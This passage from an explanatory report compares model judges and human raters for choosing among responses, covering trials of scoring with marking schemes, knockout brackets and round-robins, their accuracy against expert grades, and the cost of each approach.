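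The difference is partly due to the reference solution and marking scheme that the scoring judge had for each problem. It did much worse without them. This method also took more runs than a single knockout. Scoring 16 proofs five times each takes 80 runs, while a knockout takes 15 comparisons and a round-robin takes 120. Ma and colleagues conclude that giving the judge good information matters more than asking it for more comparisons. The company can't write a marking scheme for how much detail its users want, because that is what it hopes to learn from them.

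This trial comes closest to measuring the loss from choosing the wrong response. The chosen proofs lost 7 − 4.14 = 2.86 marks on average and the best ones lost 7 − 4.62 = 2.38, a ratio of 1.2. But that ratio is based on averages over 29 problems, while distortion is a worst case. The marks also measure correctness as judged by experts, not the preferences of a varied population.

Separate scores also did well in the trial by Yao and colleagues. One method has the judge score each response, then adds up the scores of responses that give the same answer. It beat the knockout in 11 of the 12 tests on the full set of problems. With the weak models' answers, a method that combined separate scores with pairwise comparisons did better than either alone.

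*Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) used a bracket to grade every answer instead of choosing one. In each match, a judge model scored both answers, and the one with the higher score advanced. An answer's final grade was the average of its scores.

Sandan and colleagues tested three judge models on university exam answers and translations. Grades from knockout tournaments had an average correlation of 0.475 with expert grades, compared with 0.405 when the judges saw one answer at a time. But for the largest judge, the tournament lowered the correlation on translations from 0.397 to 0.268. Exam answers that got past the first round, and so played more matches, had grades closer to the experts' than those that lost immediately, while the opposite was true for translations. Sandan and colleagues suggest that seeing other answers helps with difficult questions but can distract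 a strong judge on simple ones.

### From model judges to human raters

Price is the most obvious difference between model judges and people. Yao and colleagues quote an open model's prices as $0.039 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $0.18 per million written. If a comparison takes 3,000 tokens to read and 300 to write, it costs less than 0.02 cents, and the 4,290 labels for the company's sampled bracket would cost about 73 cents. If a human rater earns $15 an hour and needs two minutes per label, the same number would cost $2,145.

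A round-robin with 286 votes per match would cost less than $6 with the model and $17,160 with people. With human raters, the bracket's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer matches. A developer who trusts a model judge has little reason to reduce the number of matches, except when it must choose an answer within seconds for each of many requests.

When the same model judges a pair again, it mostly repeats its earlier errors. A new human rater brings different knowledge and habits, as well as different tastes, which a single model can't supply.

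Finally, most of the model trials used problems with a correct answer, where several responses can be equally good and the bracket succeeds if any of them wins. The company's drafts differ in how well they suit different users, and probably only one has the lowest total cost, so no other draft would be as good.
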